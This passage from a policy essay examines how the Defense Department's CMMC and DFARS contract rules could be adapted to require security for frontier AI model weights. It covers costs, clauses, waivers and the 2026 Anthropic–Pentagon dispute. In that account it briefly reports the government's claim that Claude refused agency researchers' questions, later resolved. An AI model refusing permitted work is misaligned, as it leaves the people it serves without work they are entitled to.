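The department estimated that Level 3 would cost a small company $2.7 million once and $490,000 a year, or about $4.2 million over three years. That could put a start-up with a modest model out of business. For a start-up that spends $500 million training a frontier model, it would add less than 1 percent to the cost, and the theft of its weights would be as dangerous as the theft of a large company's. CSIS similarly argues that a supplier's small size does not reduce the damage when weapons data is stolen.

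Universities have less money for security and many people passing through their laboratories, but few universities need a copy of a frontier model's weights. If they can run their experiments on the developer's servers, they avoid most of the security cost and the developer has one less copy to protect. Some research does need direct access to the weights, and a university doing it would need a secure room, or a grant to build one if it has none.

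Companies that adapt other developers' models are the most likely to repeat the machine shops' experience. A large contractor worried about its own liability could demand full weight security from every subcontractor that uses AI, just as prime contractors now demand Level 2 from companies without CUI. The rule could prevent this by limiting the duty to organizations that hold a copy of covered weights or control access to one. A subcontractor that only sends questions to a model would then have no weight security duty, though it would still have to protect any CUI in those questions.

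### Dividing the bill

Developers should pay for security up to about SL3. They can spread the cost over all their customers, and they benefit directly because the weights are their most valuable property. If the Defense Department paid the full cost of protecting every copy of a model through its contracts, it would be subsidizing the developer's commercial business. Those contracts may also be too small a share of the developer's sales to cover the cost.

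At the higher levels, a developer's own interest is not enough to motivate the necessary spending, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of damage, of which $1 billion would fall on the developer. Spending $100 million a year would be worthwhile for society if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than one percentage point, but worthwhile for the developer only if it lowered the chance by more than ten points. A developer considering only its own losses would therefore reject spending that lowered the chance by five points, even though society would benefit.

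The government can require the developer to spend the money anyway, which is the simplest answer for a rich company. Public money makes more sense for things that no single developer can buy, or that all of them could share: more secure chips, tests of whether those chips resist physical attack, staff vetting that draws on government records, and an independent assessment team. This would subsidize some of the best-funded companies in the country, but the government could limit the subsidy by paying for the shared work directly and leaving each developer to pay for its own buildings, staff and delays.

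## Writing the requirement into contracts and making it hold

CMMC binds a company only when a contracting officer writes it into a contract. The Defense Department's influence over a company's security therefore depends on how much that company wants defense work. A machine shop may need that work to stay in business, while a frontier AI developer has plenty of other customers.

### The clauses and what each does

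Three DFARS texts make the program binding.

| Text | Where it appears | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 252.204-7012 | Contracts, since before CMMC | Requires the company to protect CUI under NIST SP 800-171, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and keep images of affected systems |
| 252.204-7021 | Contracts, since November 2025 | Requires the company to hold a stated CMMC level for the life of the contract and affirm it every year |
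| 252.204-7025 | Invitations to bid | Warns bidders that they cannot win without the required level |

Suppose the machine shop with the landing-gear drawings bids for another contract. Its offer includes the ten-character identifier for its assessment in the supplier database, and the contracting officer looks it up. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the contract rule, allows five minutes for this step. If the database shows no current status at the required level, the officer may not award the contract. *Subpart 204.75*, the part of the purchasing rules addressed to contracting officers, applies the same ban to extending a contract or exercising an option (the department's right to buy a further period of work), so the check is repeated at each of those points.

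*Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), the text of clause 7021, provides that a company's status is no longer current if its assessment or affirmation is out of date, or if its compliance has changed since the assessment. Only the company knows whether its compliance has changed. The department's first draft would have required contractors to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about any lapse in their security. Companies objected that the term "lapse" was undefined, and the department dropped the requirement because it considered incident reports and yearly affirmations sufficient. Those may be enough for drawings, but for model weights they would let a developer switch off its limit on outgoing data and tell nobody for months, as long as no theft had been discovered.

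A contractor must include clause 7021 in any subcontract that involves the protected information and confirm before signing that the subcontractor holds the required CMMC level. The database shows each company only its own records, so the contractor relies on a screenshot from the subcontractor. Because the government has no contract with the subcontractor, it can act only through the company that hired the subcontractor. If a rule for weights copied this arrangement, a frontier developer would have to enforce it on the cloud companies that host its models, some of which are larger than the developer and hard to replace.

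### Dates, waivers and exclusions

The department planned to bring the levels into contracts in four phases, one year apart. The table's dates come from the department, and its descriptions come from two law firms, Paul Hastings and Pillsbury.

| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
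| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 for new contracts | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Outside assessment at Level 2 before options; Level 3 for new contracts | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The appropriate level in all applicable contracts and options | Suspended |

The regulation still contains the 2028 date. Until then, program offices choose which contracts include clause 7021. From then on, contracting officers are supposed to include it whenever a contractor's own systems will handle the protected information. If the department keeps both that date and the ban on outside assessments, the requirement will be universal, but companies will assess their own compliance.

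The July suspension removed only the requirement for outside assessments. Clause 7012, which creates the duty to protect information, remains in force, and so does clause 7021, with a self-assessment level filled in its blank. According to a law firm analysis on Mondaq, contracting officers must delete the outside assessment requirement from existing contracts before the next option or during the next routine modification, so some older contracts may have kept it for a while.

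Waivers, by contrast, affect one purchase at a time. Senior acquisition officials can approve them, but in response to comments on its contract rule, the Department of Defense said they are at the program office's discretion and are settled before the contracting officer becomes involved. The office that wants the product therefore has a large say in whether anyone verifies the seller's security.

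The exclusion for off-the-shelf goods covers awards made solely for products that a company sells in quantity to the public and offers to the government unmodified. It does not cover commercial products and services in general. A model delivered as a standard software file might therefore be exempt, while access to a model on the developer's servers would probably count as a commercial service and still be subject to CMMC. The department does not track how many companies the exclusion exempts. Relying on its specialists' judgment, it assumed that the exclusion exempts a quarter of the 18,370 companies that won work only through commercial purchasing procedures.

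### What a developer would lose by refusing

In July 2025 the department announced AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of up to $200 million each, though the companies may have received much less. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), a news summary, dates Anthropic's contract to that month.

Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The full $200 million, paid in a single year, would be about 0.3 percent of that. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, which would halve the yearly share to about 0.15 percent. The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, so an award of the same size would be at most 0.5 percent of it.

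The May 2026 agreements, under which eight companies are putting AI on the department's classified networks, may be worth more. But even $1 billion a year would be about 1.5 percent of $65 billion.

These amounts limit how much security the department can obtain by threatening to withdraw its business. A two-year award at the ceiling pays $100 million a year. If the developer kept 30 percent as profit, it would earn $30 million a year and, considering the contract alone, would refuse any clause that cost more. The department estimates that CMMC Level 3 costs a large company about $11.2 million a year, which is less than that profit. Security work costing 20 times as much would come to $224 million a year, more than the contract pays.

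The calculation leaves out two things that favor the department. Developers already pay for much of this security, so only the additional cost would count against the contract. The department can also stop its other contractors from using a developer's products in defense work, which is a much larger loss to the developer than the contract itself.

### Both sides walked away

The dispute between the department and Anthropic tested this in 2026, although it concerned limits on use rather than security. The department wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in February it rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove those limits.

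On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That ruling concerned a law about adversaries compromising military systems. It left the department free to buy from someone else and Anthropic free to refuse terms, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

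On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. The government pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public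 statements.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

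The dispute cost Anthropic more than its own contract. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that the company claims billions of dollars in missed business. No court has established that figure. If it were $3 billion, it would be 15 times the contract's $200 million ceiling and nearly 5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, about 400 times the contract's ceiling.

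The department found it harder to stop using Claude completely. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that it no longer used Claude for "war activities". But in May he had called the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling.

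So each side was willing to lose the other's business over a term it cared about. A security clause is easier to agree on, since the developer would be protecting its own property, and Anthropic already claims to do much of what such a clause would require. I am less sure that the department would enforce it. It excluded a major supplier for restricting the department's use of a model, but its treatment of CMMC gives little reason to think it would exclude one for weak security.

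The appeals court's ruling may have given the department that power, however. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose terms conflict with its needs. Poorly guarded weights make it easier for "any person" to study or tamper with a model, so the department could try to exclude a developer on that ground. No court appears to have considered this argument.

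### Ways around a DFARS clause

A DFARS clause applies only to purchases that follow the DFARS, and AI purchases often do not. Congress lets the department make "other transactions", agreements outside the normal purchasing rules that it uses mainly for research and prototypes, and Anthropic described its July 2025 award as one of these. Officials can negotiate an equivalent security term into such an agreement, but no clause is included automatically. The department can also buy a model as a commercial service through simplified procedures, where a new clause applies only if the department decides to apply it, as it did for CMMC. Or it can buy access through a cloud company, which binds the developer only if the cloud company passes the requirement on. Section 1513 covers "other agreements" as well as contracts, so writing the AI requirements only into the DFARS would defy Congress's evident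 purpose.

These routes are getting easier. Holland & Knight report that the September memo on fixed-price contracts also requires decisions within 15 business days on whether a product or service is commercial, and sets a preference for awarding other transactions directly. MeriTalk reported that Michael ordered a study in October of how the department buys commercial AI and cloud services for classified networks, including whether the DFARS suits such purchases. The study is due to take up to a year.

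CMMC also would not cover the servers on which the eight companies run models for classified work. *Subpart 204.75* applies only to a contractor's unclassified systems, and those servers come under separate rules.

### What to fix in law

The department could stop CMMC's outside audits with a memo because, as it read the law behind the program, the audits were not required. A law on weight security should therefore include the parts that officials will be most tempted to drop: a duty to protect every copy of the weights, an assessment by someone other than the developer, and a limit on how long the department may suspend either without going back to Congress. The department could keep control of the list of technical requirements.

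The argument against this is that laws become outdated. If Congress had capped outgoing data at a level suited to a 1-terabyte model, the cap would be far too loose for a dangerous model a tenth of the size. Even CMMC's regulations, which are easier to change than a statute, lag behind the NIST standard they cite. But Congress passes a defense policy act every year, so it could correct a mistake fairly soon. A law also works only if someone enforces it, and the June deadline in Section 1513 passed without any public sign of the required update. Putting the audit in statute would still help, because it would probably make a suspension slower and more visible, but it would not rule one out.

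### When the check happens

CMMC bars awards to companies without a CMMC status because contractors' security promises went unchecked for years. Several companies asked the department to let them earn the status after winning, and one asked whether spot checks could replace the general requirement. The department refused, saying that its program rule allowed neither. The case for checking before award is stronger for model weights, because an assessment done after a theft cannot get the file back.

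The main objection to requiring an assessment is the delay. The department may want a new model within weeks of its release, and a program office would blame a six-week assessment for putting it behind. Assessing the developer's systems rather than each model or bid would reduce the delay, since one result could serve every contract and a new model would need only a check of what had changed. CMMC already lets a company use one assessment of its network for several contracts.

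A condition of award also fails if nobody enforces it, as the allegations against ILC Dover suggest. There are about ten developers, so one named official could be responsible for every decision.

### Dates that depend on assessors

CMMC's phases were scheduled by date, and nothing in the schedule required the department to confirm that there were enough assessors before starting the next phase. Under the contract rule's estimates, the requirements would reach 1,104 small companies in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 from the fourth year on, a twelvefold jump in the last step. Most of those companies would have needed only a self-assessment, but there were still too few assessors, and the department stopped the program.

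A weight-security rule could start each stage once assessors can finish that stage's work within, say, six months. If an assessment takes six weeks, one team would need 60 weeks to assess ten developers, and three teams would need 24. The first stage could cover the three or four developers with the most capable models, which one team could assess in 18 to 24 weeks.

If the requirement's start dates depend on the department's assessment capacity, an administration that disliked the rule could keep it from ever starting by leaving the assessment team unstaffed. The rule therefore also needs a final start date. After that date, a developer whose assessment is late through no fault of its own would get provisional approval, and the department would have to explain the delay to Congress. Hardware that takes years to build needs a separate schedule.

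### Who may waive

CMMC leaves waiver decisions too close to the people who need the product. A program manager is responsible for delivering a system on time, but a stolen drawing may harm someone else's program years later. For weight security, an official who does not buy models, such as the deputy secretary, should decide on waivers. Each waiver should name the model, expire after a set period, and be sent to the congressional defense committees with the reason for granting it.

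This could be too rigid in a war. The department used Claude in the Iran war even after falling out with its supplier, which suggests that commanders will use the model they need and leave the paperwork for later. A 30-day emergency waiver for commanders would at least put such cases on record. If individual waivers are very hard to get, officials may also look for ways to remove the requirement altogether. The July suspension lifted the outside assessment requirement from every contract at once.

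### An outline clause

A clause that drew on this record might run as follows.

1. It applies to any contract, order or other agreement through which the department uses a covered model, including commercial services, off-the-shelf software and access bought through another company.
2. An annex names the covered models, and the developer may dispute an entry.
3. The developer protects every copy of those models' weights, and the systems that control access to them, to at least SL3.
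4. A government-led team assesses the developer before the department first uses a covered model, then at least once a year and before any extension.
5. The developer closes a serious gap within a day or takes the affected copies offline.
6. It reports a suspected theft within 72 hours and the failure of a listed safeguard within 24.
7. Any company that holds a copy accepts the same duties and lets the team inspect it directly.
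8. Only the deputy secretary may waive the assessment, for up to 90 days at a time and with notice to Congress, apart from the 30-day emergency waiver.
9. The duties continue for two years after the department stops using the model, unless anyone can already download a more capable one.

Naming the models avoids a problem that National Law Review's *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule Implementing Contractor Requirements* (2025) identified in CMMC, where a contractor learns that CUI is present but has no direct way to challenge the label. Direct inspection of cloud companies replaces the screenshots. The obligations continue for two years after the contract ends because a thief could still use the weights. Developers would probably resist this term most, since they would bear the cost after the customer had left.

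The weakest point is the penalty. If a developer breaks the clause, the department can withhold payment or stop buying, but neither does much harm to a company that earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from the contract. Excluding the developer from the whole supply chain would do more harm, but it would also deprive the department of the model, and once the two years ran out the department would have no contract through which to ask for anything. The clause would not bind a developer that never sells to the department, however good its models were.
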